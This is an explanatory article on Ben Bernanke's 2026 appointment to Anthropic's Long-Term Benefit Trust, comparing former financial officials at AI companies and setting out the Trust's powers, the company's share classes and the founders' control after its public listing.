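# Former central bankers on the oversight bodies of AI companies

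## Which former financial officials oversee or advise AI companies?

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in July 2026. Anthropic is a leading AI company that develops the Claude models. The Trust is a group of up to five outsiders who elect most of the company's directors and whose task is to hold it to its public mission. Former central bankers commonly go on to commercial banks, investment firms and universities. Very few have taken a post at an AI developer, and Bernanke appears to be the only one of those few who ran a central bank.

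Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July 2026, and Singh reported it for Reuters the same day. According to Anthropic's announcement, Bernanke spent more than two decades as an academic economist before entering government. For much of that time he was at Princeton, where he chaired the economics department and studied the Great Depression and the role of banks in financial crises. That research won him the Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences in 2022. At the Federal Reserve, he led the response to the 2008 financial crisis, and he is now a Distinguished Fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In a statement, he said that how AI turns out "will depend, in part, on the institutions we build around it".

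According to Quartz, Anthropic said his main contribution would be economic analysis, in particular tracking how AI affects the wider economy. But a trustee also has a say in who sits on the board, and so indirectly influences decisions that have little to do with economics.

Three trustees were already serving. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy institute, and Anthropic cited his years at the National Security Council and the State Department when he joined. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had been a trustee only since January, when Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Cuéllar left in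 August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, and that Christopher Stubbs joined in October. That left Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs as trustees, with one seat empty.

### What a central banker does

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money, and its best-known task is setting a short-term interest rate. Commercial banks keep accounts at the central bank, and the rate it pays or charges on that money affects what they charge households and firms for mortgages and loans. When the rate rises, borrowing becomes more expensive, people spend less, and prices tend to rise more slowly, often only after a year or more. At the Fed, a committee with up to twelve voting members sets the rate, relying largely on statistics on employment, prices and output. Because the rate applies to the whole economy, the committee can set it without knowing the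 internal condition of any particular firm.

Supervising banks is a different job. Supervisors examine what loans a bank has made, how well its managers control risk, and whether it has enough capital, meaning money from its owners that can absorb losses before depositors suffer. Much of what they learn is confidential. If they find problems, they can order the bank to raise more capital or stop paying dividends. Central banks also lend in a panic, when creditors all want their money back at once and even a sound bank may run out of cash. This emergency lending took up much of Bernanke's time in 2008.

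Countries divide the jobs of setting interest rates and supervising banks differently, so former central bankers can have quite different experience. The Fed does both, though it shares supervision with other US agencies, and Bernanke was responsible for both as chair. At the Bank of England, a separate committee supervises banks while the Monetary Policy Committee votes on interest rates, and its members can serve a full term without ever examining a bank. Experience as a supervisor is arguably more relevant to overseeing an AI company, since the risks arise inside one firm and that firm holds most of the information about them.

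### The public benefit corporation and the Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public purpose stated in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

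Directors of an ordinary US company who give up profit to benefit outsiders generally have to defend the choice as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to consider other interests, but the legal form does not settle how much weight each interest should get. By itself, it also still lets shareholders elect the directors, so they can replace a board they find too generous to the public.

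Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five members with no financial stake, whose power to choose directors would grow in stages until it covered a majority of the board. The Trust elects these directors through Class T stock, a special class of shares with no right to profits. Unlike an ordinary trust, which manages property for named beneficiaries, it serves a purpose that mirrors the company's own, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the serving trustees have since chosen new ones in consultation with the company.

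According to the prospectus, Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The list does not include economics or finance, and Bernanke fits it only under public policy.

### Trustees, directors and advisers

Oversight posts at AI companies vary considerably in decision-making power, and news reports of appointments tend to obscure this variation.

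Directors have the most direct power. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and votes on the company's largest decisions, and each director owes the company a legal duty. The closest thing to a precedent for Bernanke's appointment is Roger Ferguson's seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Ferguson was Vice Chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1999 to 2006, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting*, and left the year Bernanke became Chairman. He then ran TIAA, a large US pension provider, until 2021. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that he has been a director since 2016, well before chatbots became a business, and lists him as a candidate for another year.

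Alphabet's shareholders elect every director annually and can remove any director with or without cause. The company expects its board to represent the best interests of shareholders as a whole and requires directors to own shares. Ferguson directly held 8,534 shares of one class at the end of 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Roger W. Ferguson Jr* (2026), a summary of a securities filing. He therefore gains when the share price rises, which is usually the purpose of such ownership rules.

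Ferguson also chairs Alphabet's audit committee. Under the company's *Audit Committee* charter, members oversee financial reporting, the outside auditors, and operational risks such as reliability and business continuity. They can investigate any matter that comes to their attention, with full access to the company's records, facilities and employees, but the charter gives them no specific task concerning the safety of AI models. Ferguson's role is financial oversight of a very large listed company that builds AI among other things.

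Trustees choose directors but do not sit on the board themselves. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026. The Trust was entitled to fill four and had filled three, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Shareholders had elected the other three directors. Bernanke holds none of the seven seats, so he has no vote on the board, but he and his fellow trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions. Trustees own no Anthropic shares and receive no share of its profits. The company pays them only for their time and service. They have less power than Ferguson over any single decision and, unlike him, do not gain directly from a higher share price.

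Advisers have no power to make decisions for a company, which may ignore their opinions, and their obligations are whatever the two sides have agreed. Some receive a fee or shares and others work for nothing, so an outsider can infer little about a person's incentives from the title "adviser". In April 2025, Anthropic set up an Economic Advisory Council to comment on what AI does to jobs and growth, and to help shape the research agenda of the Anthropic Economic Index, its project to measure AI's effect on the economy (Anthropic, 2025). Silvana Tenreyro, a professor at the London School of Economics, was among the council's first eight members, and two more joined in May. Anthropic did not state whether it pays them.

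Tenreyro was an external member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, an outside expert with a full vote on interest rates. The Bank's biography, *Silvana Tenreyro*, gives her term as 5 July 2017 to 4 July 2023. The council's role gives her no say over Anthropic's models, directors or spending, so she is not one of the company's overseers.

### How small the group is

The table compares these three with people whose careers are similar in some respects. Two people in the comparison group currently head banks and also have roles at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and a commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation like Anthropic.

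| Person | Office or job | AI company and post | Date of appointment | What the post allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Bernanke | Chair of the Federal Reserve, 2006–2014 | Anthropic, trustee | July 2026 | Takes part in electing and removing most directors; advises |
| Roger Ferguson | Vice Chairman of the Federal Reserve, 1999–2006 | Alphabet, director and chair of the audit committee | 2016 (as director) | Votes on board decisions; leads oversight of accounts and auditors |
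| Silvana Tenreyro | External member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, 2017–2023 | Anthropic, member of the Economic Advisory Council | April 2025 | Advises on economic research |
| Tomas Philipson (comparison: former White House economist) | Member and Acting Chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, between 2017 and 2020 | Anthropic, member of the Economic Advisory Council | April 2025 | Advises on economic research |
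| David Vélez (comparison: serving bank chief) | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | OpenAI, director of the Foundation and of the commercial arm | July 2026 | Votes on both boards |
| Robin Vince (comparison: serving bank chief) | Chairman and chief executive of BNY | OpenAI, director of the Foundation and of the commercial arm | July 2026 | Votes on both boards |

Only the first three were central bankers, and only Bernanke ran a central bank. Ferguson was second in command at one, and Tenreyro had one of nine votes on a committee that sets interest rates. Only two of the three have formal power over the company concerned, and they hold it at different companies under quite different rules. The count leaves out former finance ministers, who dealt mainly with taxation and public spending. With so few cases, it is too early to speak of a revolving door between central banks and AI developers,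 at least in the usual sense of officials joining the banks they once regulated, since neither the Fed nor the Bank of England licenses AI models.

The advisory council has stronger ties to the White House than to central banking. Besides Philipson, it includes John List of the University of Chicago, who worked at the Council of Economic Advisers in 2002 and 2003. The Council of Economic Advisers advises the US president on the economy but doesn't set interest rates or supervise banks.

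More of the voting members come from private finance. OpenAI announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince on 21 July 2026, less than two weeks after Bernanke's. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted them as preparation for selling shares to the public. At Alphabet, Ferguson serves on the audit committee with Marty Chávez, a former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, and Robin Washington, president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce.

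Vélez and Vince have experience of bank regulation as heads of regulated companies. *OpenAI appoints fintech chiefs to governance boards* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Vélez founded Nubank in Brazil in 2013 and built it into a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Nubank also has conditional approval to open a national bank in the United States. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including as chief risk officer and treasurer, before he took over BNY in 2022. BNY is a custody bank, which holds and keeps track of securities for other investors. Both men still run their banks while they sit on OpenAI's boards, whereas Bernanke left the Fed twelve years before he became a trustee. Vince is also a member of the International Advisory Board of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and bank supervisor.

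## Why do AI companies want former financial officials?

Anthropic cited the economy in explaining Bernanke's appointment. Observers have offered other explanations, mostly that choosing him would impress bank regulators, investors or the US government. Several of these could be true at once, and the people who chose him have said little publicly about how they weighed these reasons.

The choice was also up to the serving trustees, not Anthropic's executives, so a motive the executives might have had, such as a smoother share sale, may not explain it. Outsiders cannot observe anyone's motives directly, but they can check whether events before and after July 2026 fit each explanation.

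### Jobs and the economy

In Anthropic's announcement, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, argued that AI may affect the economy more than any other technology in modern history. She said Anthropic has a duty to understand those effects and act on them, and that Bernanke's judgement would help it anticipate what happens to workforces. Bernanke's own statement focused on the institutions around AI and did not mention jobs. He praised Anthropic's "unique governance structure" as an attempt to make the long-run benefits far outweigh the risks.

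第一财经's *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic监督机构 将关注AI就业与金融风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, lists Ben Bernanke's particular concerns as white-collar employment, the labour market and the financial risks of the AI investment boom. The last is an unusual concern for a trustee of Anthropic, since the boom pays for the company's growth.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned repeatedly that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work within years. By 5 May 2026 he had softened his tone, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported from a company briefing in New York in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. In office work, the idea is that if AI does 90% of a job, people concentrate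 on the remaining 10% and produce far more. Their services become cheaper, customers buy more of them, and employment may hold up. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could still cause great disruption.

Lichtenberg saw two possible explanations for the change. Either new evidence had changed Amodei's view, or the gloomy forecast had become too politically damaging. In either case, a well-known outside economist could help the company work out which forecast is right and make its statements about jobs sound less self-serving.

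Central bankers have relevant expertise. To forecast prices, they need to know how AI is changing output and investment. Denis Beau, First Deputy Governor of the Bank of France, said in an April 2026 speech, *The challenges posed by AI from the perspective of the central bank*, that AI affects GDP through several demand and supply channels and that economists find the total effect hard to quantify. The effect on investment is easier to see. French spending on data centre construction has grown by a factor of 2.5. A former Fed chair has spent years making decisions on this kind of incomplete evidence.

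The Trust's earlier appointments also support the stated reason. Anthropic presented Fontaine's appointment as a response to the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that the Trust needed leaders who understood competition between nations, and cited Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs. Each new trustee brought expertise in a policy field that the Trust wanted to strengthen, and economics was a plausible next one.

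But if economic advice were the main purpose, a trusteeship would be an odd way to get it. Anthropic had set up its Economic Advisory Council more than a year earlier, and a seat there would have given it Bernanke's opinions without giving him a say over the board. One would also expect to see some economic work with his name on it. The July announcement said he would "lend his insight" to the company's economic research, and that promise appears to be the only public trace of his involvement so far, though five months is a short time for such work. His field is harder to explain, because he made his name studying depressions and bank failures, and a company that mainly wanted to understand the future of office work could have picked a labour economist.

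### The alarm over Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026, financial authorities began to worry that one of Anthropic's models could help cause bank failures. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Anthropic said the model could do this in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to, and the company at first gave access to only a few technology and finance firms.

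On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, to a meeting at the Treasury on short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Anthropic's model and were defending their systems. Regulators classify all the invited banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could endanger the rest of the financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole system and was unrelated to the Trump administration's separate dispute with Anthropic. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*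 (2026).

Other authorities followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting with banks and insurers. A week later, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), Mythos dominated the discussions, although most attendees had expected to talk about the conflict in the Middle East. Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England, called the threat from such models "a very serious challenge". He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, through which the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions coordinate their work. In May, Anthropic agreed to brief the Board's members at Bailey's request,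 according to Reuters' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026).

Bernanke joined the Trust less than two months after that. On the day of the announcement, The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) interpreted the choice as a bid for credibility with these people. The timing and his experience fit that interpretation. Bernanke supervised banks and managed a financial panic, and regulators would probably take him more seriously on financial stability than anyone already at Anthropic.

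There is less evidence that Anthropic has used Bernanke in this way. Its announcement did not mention Mythos, cyber risk or the banking system. There is no public report of Bernanke meeting with the Fed, the Bank of England or the Financial Stability Board on the company's behalf, and such meetings are not part of a trustee's job. Anthropic also did not need him to gain access to Bailey, who had asked for the briefing himself.

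The authorities remained worried after the appointment. At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which Bailey told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI (the most capable models). He asked governments to prioritise safe and responsible release, and warned that borrowing by investors and optimism about AI could make a fall in share prices worse. The letter is weak evidence about whether Bernanke's reputation helped, because Bailey was writing about the whole industry and a new trustee at one developer does not change what its models can do to a bank's software.

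### Investors and the share sale

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Bernanke's appointment came five weeks later.

In *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 杨 suggested that Anthropic may have chosen Bernanke to signal sound governance before its share sale, and argued that the quality of its governance would directly affect the sale's prospects. Investors were about to buy into a company where a handful of outsiders choose most of the board, and they might well prefer those outsiders to include someone known for calm judgement in a crisis.

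If Anthropic recruited Bernanke mainly for investors' benefit, it made surprisingly little use of him. Its executives met prospective investors in October and stressed its fast-growing revenue and advancing technology, while many of the Trust's terms remained undisclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. The prospectus followed a few days later. On its cover, Anthropic calls the governance structure "novel" and refers readers to a section on the risks it creates. Bernanke's name does not appear there, and the description of the trustees' expertise leaves out finance.

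Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each and expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, including the proceeds of a simultaneous private sale. The company's revenue is a simpler explanation for this success than its trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than three months earlier. Bernanke's presence doesn't seem to have settled doubts about the company's structure, since newspapers were still asking about it after the shares began trading, as in the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). He may have reassured some investors privately, but there is no sign that Anthropic relied on him to do so.

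### Standing in Washington

Anthropic also had political trouble. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in April a federal appeals court declined for the time being to suspend the label, Bloomberg reported. A second dispute, over the cybersecurity of Anthropic's products, followed in June. The White House pressed the company to withdraw its Fable 5 model. When Anthropic refused, the government imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. Both Mythos and Fable went offline for a time, according to 杨. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, eight days before it announced Bernanke's appointment.

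The dates suggest a link between the June dispute and Bernanke's appointment, but they don't fit especially well. A search for a trustee of this rank probably takes longer than a few weeks, so this one probably began before the dispute. The models were also available again by the time Bernanke joined.

Bernanke's background is also a poor match. A company that wanted a trustee to help with an export-control dispute would look for someone with national security experience or close ties to the current administration. Bernanke's field was monetary policy, and he left government in 2014. Fontaine was a better match. He was already a trustee and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

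Anthropic's later behaviour also suggests that it treats government relations as a job for its managers. In August it hired Cuéllar away from the Trust to run global affairs, and in September Dario Amodei went to the White House himself. The political problem remained in the autumn, when Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) mentioned it in the headline of their article on the prospectus, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. A respected name may have helped a little in Washington, but this motive has the least evidence of all those suggested.

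### OpenAI's two bankers

OpenAI made its own financial appointments twelve days after Anthropic, and its reasons are easier to identify. The OpenAI Foundation said Vélez and Vince understood how technology can reshape industries and drive economic growth, and praised their record of combining innovation with disciplined governance. It also mentioned their philanthropy, which is relevant to a nonprofit. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would help as OpenAI serves "more businesses and people around the world". These reasons are mostly commercial and fit Dina's view that OpenAI was preparing for a share sale, which could come as early as 2027.

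Anthropic was closer to its own share sale and could have made the same kind of choice, but the Trust selected Bernanke, a retired public official. Both companies evidently saw some value in financial experience that summer, but OpenAI's choice looks much more like preparation for investors. This contrast makes it less likely that Bernanke's appointment was aimed mainly at investors.

OpenAI looked to a researcher, not its bankers, for expertise in AI safety. In September, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Taylor said Christiano would strengthen the work of the board's Safety and Security Committee. In October, none of Anthropic's four trustees was an alignment researcher by profession.

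### Can a signal bind the company?

Sceptics think Bernanke's appointment is mostly a signal that makes Anthropic look well supervised without changing its decisions. The Next Web reported doubts that such structures constrain companies much in practice, and pointed to OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, only for him to return within days. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust, which Bernanke joined, looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that the founders can overrule it if Anthropic's employees side with them. The company's stock market listing may also increase commercial pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the listing as a test of Anthropic's commitment to its mission.

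If the sceptics are right, the appointment could even do some harm. Regulators and customers who recognise the name may assume that someone is checking the models closely, and so ask fewer questions themselves.

The Trust's supporters reply that a famous trustee is harder to ignore. Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model and the trustees object. The managers could ignore an unknown trustee, and few people would notice if that person resigned. But if Bernanke resigned and explained why, newspapers around the world would report it, and the regulators and investors whom his presence had reassured would become suspicious. Anthropic has more to lose from his resignation the more it benefits from his name, so an appointment that began as a signal can still restrain the company.

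This also helps to explain why a company would accept such a restraint. Outsiders have little reason to believe a developer's promise to be careful, but the promise becomes more credible when breaking it would harm the company. The trustees have an even more direct interest, because a colleague whom managers cannot easily ignore gives them all more influence. Shah said that Bernanke's expertise, independence and judgement were the standard the Trust looks for "as AI's impact grows". The reputational motive arguably fits the trustees, who chose him, better than the executives.

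The threat works only if Bernanke finds out about a bad decision in time, recognises that it is bad, and is willing to object in public. If Anthropic made misleading claims about jobs, he could probably recognise them without much help. But he would depend on others to judge whether a model is safe to release, so managers would have less to fear from his disagreement. His reputation could also make him more reluctant to speak, since resigning in protest would mean admitting that he had lent his name to the wrong company. If he left quietly instead, outsiders would not know why.

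The clearest evidence would be a case where Anthropic changed course because the trustees objected, or where a trustee made a disagreement public. Neither appears to have happened so far. The lack of such cases is hard to interpret, because managers who drop a plan for fear that a trustee will resign are unlikely to announce it, and the trustee then has no reason to resign. Other industries have had former officials on their boards for decades, and their experience offers a better test than a single five-month-old appointment.

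## What can a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

Bernanke's legal powers at Anthropic come from a single share of stock that he and the other trustees control together. With that share they can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. They also have the right to early warning of certain major decisions and the right to ask for information. They advise the board and management but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Bernanke's reputation may also give him influence at the company.

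When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it created another special share for its founders. How the founders use that share now affects what the trustees can achieve.

### Why Anthropic created the Trust

When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it argued that boards are under pressure to put shareholders' financial interests first because shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and because directors are often paid partly in shares. Becoming a public benefit corporation did not solve this, because that legal form gives the public no way to hold directors to their wider duties.

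Anthropic based its case for the trust on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who took no part in it. Factory pollution is the textbook example, and Anthropic also mentioned the risk that banks create for the whole financial system. People living downwind of a factory usually can't bargain with its owner the way customers and suppliers can. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, including national security risks and economic disruption, before the law caught up. It therefore set up "a different kind of stockholder", whose only interest in the company is its public purpose.

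An early version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. It was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. In the final version, five voting trustees make the decisions. A Delaware trust institution serves as an additional, administrative trustee, with a few narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware law.

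### From one director to four

The trustees' power over the board grew in stages. Three lawyers who worked on the Trust described the original plan in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The Trust's Class T stock would let it elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. The slow start gave the company time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also reflected a belief that young companies work better with fewer people to consult.

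The board later grew to seven seats, four of which the Trust could fill. In April 2026, the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that Trust appointees now made up a majority of the board. Those appointees were Narasimhan, Hastings, Liddell and Jay Kreps. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October, according to loops. This left six directors, three from each side. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive would break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had split evenly over whether to delay a model, Dario Amodei could have decided.

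Bernanke joined while that seat was empty. Filling it was probably the most important decision he could make in his first months, since the Trust's right to choose a majority of the directors has little effect while one of the board seats it fills is vacant.

### Removal, notice and information

The trustees can remove any director elected through the Class T share, which gives them influence between appointments. They cannot remove the other three directors, who include Dario Amodei. Four directors voting together could still dismiss him as chief executive, though he would remain on the board. The trustees do not appear to have removed anyone so far.

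Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain actions that could significantly change the company. Examples that loops found in the certificate include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The right to notice is not a veto. If Anthropic planned to hand one of its best models to another company, the trustees would find out beforehand, but they would have to persuade the directors or replace them in time to prevent it.

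The Trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz reported in October, but only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the prospectus where Anthropic explicitly says that the Trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The prospectus is the better source, because US law makes a company liable to investors for false statements in it.

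The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. According to the lawyers' account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees would seem to be entitled to see the results of safety tests. But Anthropic makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies, and trustees can only ask for things they know or suspect exist.

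### One vote among five

Neither Anthropic's account of the Trust nor the lawyers' gives the voting rule for ordinary decisions. If a motion needs a simple majority of the trustees in office, it needs three votes whether all five seats are filled or only four, as in late October. In either case, Bernanke's vote decides the result only when exactly two of the other trustees support the motion.

If each of the other trustees were equally likely to vote either way, his vote would be decisive three times in eight, whether there were four trustees or five. In practice it is probably decisive less often, because trustees discuss matters beforehand and are likely to agree on most of them.

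A trustee acting alone can ask questions, try to persuade colleagues and managers, and resign. It is less clear whether he can demand documents without the other trustees' support, since the lawyers describe the right to information as belonging to the trustees as a group. Terms last only one year, so a trustee who often disagrees with the others needs their votes to stay.

Suppose Bernanke believed Anthropic was about to release a model before finishing its safety tests. He could ask for the results and raise his concern with managers and directors. If they disagreed, he would need at least two other trustees to join him in warning the directors the Trust had elected that they might lose their seats, and in replacing them if the warning failed. The new directors would have to examine the evidence themselves, and four of them would have to agree before the board could tell management to delay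 the release.

None of these steps would automatically delay the model's release, so Anthropic could go ahead with it before the trustees had finished. Their power over directors is better suited to slower problems, such as a board that neglects safety for a year.

### Directors make up their own minds

Directors chosen by the Trust do not take orders from it. Their legal duty is to the company, and they would be neglecting that duty if they simply voted as a trustee told them. The trustees can choose people who take safety seriously and decline to reappoint those who don't, but they can't guarantee how anyone will vote on a particular model.

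The lack of direct control is partly deliberate. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where the company sees little conflict between profit and the public good. Anthropic had extreme events in mind. For example, it wrote that the Trust could make sure the company's leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor reaches the market first.

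The release of a new model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic releases models several times a year, so it is a routine commercial decision, but it is also the point at which a dangerous model would reach the public. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) put the question of who has the final say to Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier said he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

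At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision directly and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This authority appears in a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the directors to stop a release.

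OpenAI's structure therefore looks stronger on paper for stopping a single release, but it is harder to judge how either structure works in practice. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders cannot easily tell how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

### The share sale

Anthropic amended its prospectus soon after filing it, adding third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, Rijo (2026) reported on 3 November in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on 18 November, and Anthropic set the share price the same day (Anthropic, 2026).

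Trading opened the next day on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) described the sale as the biggest public stock offering ever. It closed on 20 November. According to Anthropic (2026), it covered 1,127,000,000 Class A shares, including 147 million that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. At $83 each, the shares were worth about $93.5 billion.

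A valuation of $1.5 trillion at that price implies about 18 billion shares, so buyers in the public offering received roughly 6% of the company. Their influence over it is much smaller than that, because Anthropic has five classes of stock and the one it sold to the public has the smaller share of the general vote.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
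| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for three directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four directors; no general vote | No |

### The founders' share

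The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally. The Founder LLC holds it on behalf of Anthropic's seven founders. In the filing, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

The share's number of votes adjusts to keep its percentage of the total vote the same. If there were 10 billion Class A shares with one vote each, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 11.04 billion. The company can therefore keep selling stock without reducing the founders' control.

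Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that they could keep their say over the Class F vote even after giving away 98%. Founder control of this kind has become common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

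The Class F share has no vote in electing the Trust's four directors, and the Class T share has none in electing the other three or on general matters. The founders' 50.1% and the Trust's four seats therefore give power over different decisions, and Popular AI warns against adding them together.

The founders and the four directors elected by the Trust can each block a merger or a change to the company's certificate of incorporation, because Delaware law generally requires approval from the board and then from the shareholders. If someone offered to buy Anthropic, those four directors could refuse to put the deal to a shareholder vote, and the founders could vote down a deal that the board supported.

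The trustees have the advantage in board decisions, such as who runs the company, while the founders have it in shareholder decisions, which may include the future of the Trust.

### Changing or ending the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, its lawyers described three ways to make major changes to the Trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. Until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

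Unless Anthropic has changed these terms, the trustees and directors can no longer expand the trustees' powers by agreement alone, because the trustees can now elect four of the seven directors. This limit makes sense because the trustees could otherwise appoint a friendly board and then agree with it to give themselves more power.

The shareholders' power to act alone protects them from trustees who misuse their position. It is also the greatest threat to the Trust, because investors could use it to remove a Trust they found too cautious. Anthropic therefore made the required majority rise as the Trust gained power, but neither its account nor the lawyers' includes the figure. The Financial Times has reported a threshold of 85% of voting power. This is best treated as unconfirmed, because it does not appear on the cover of the prospectus, where Anthropic summarises the share structure.

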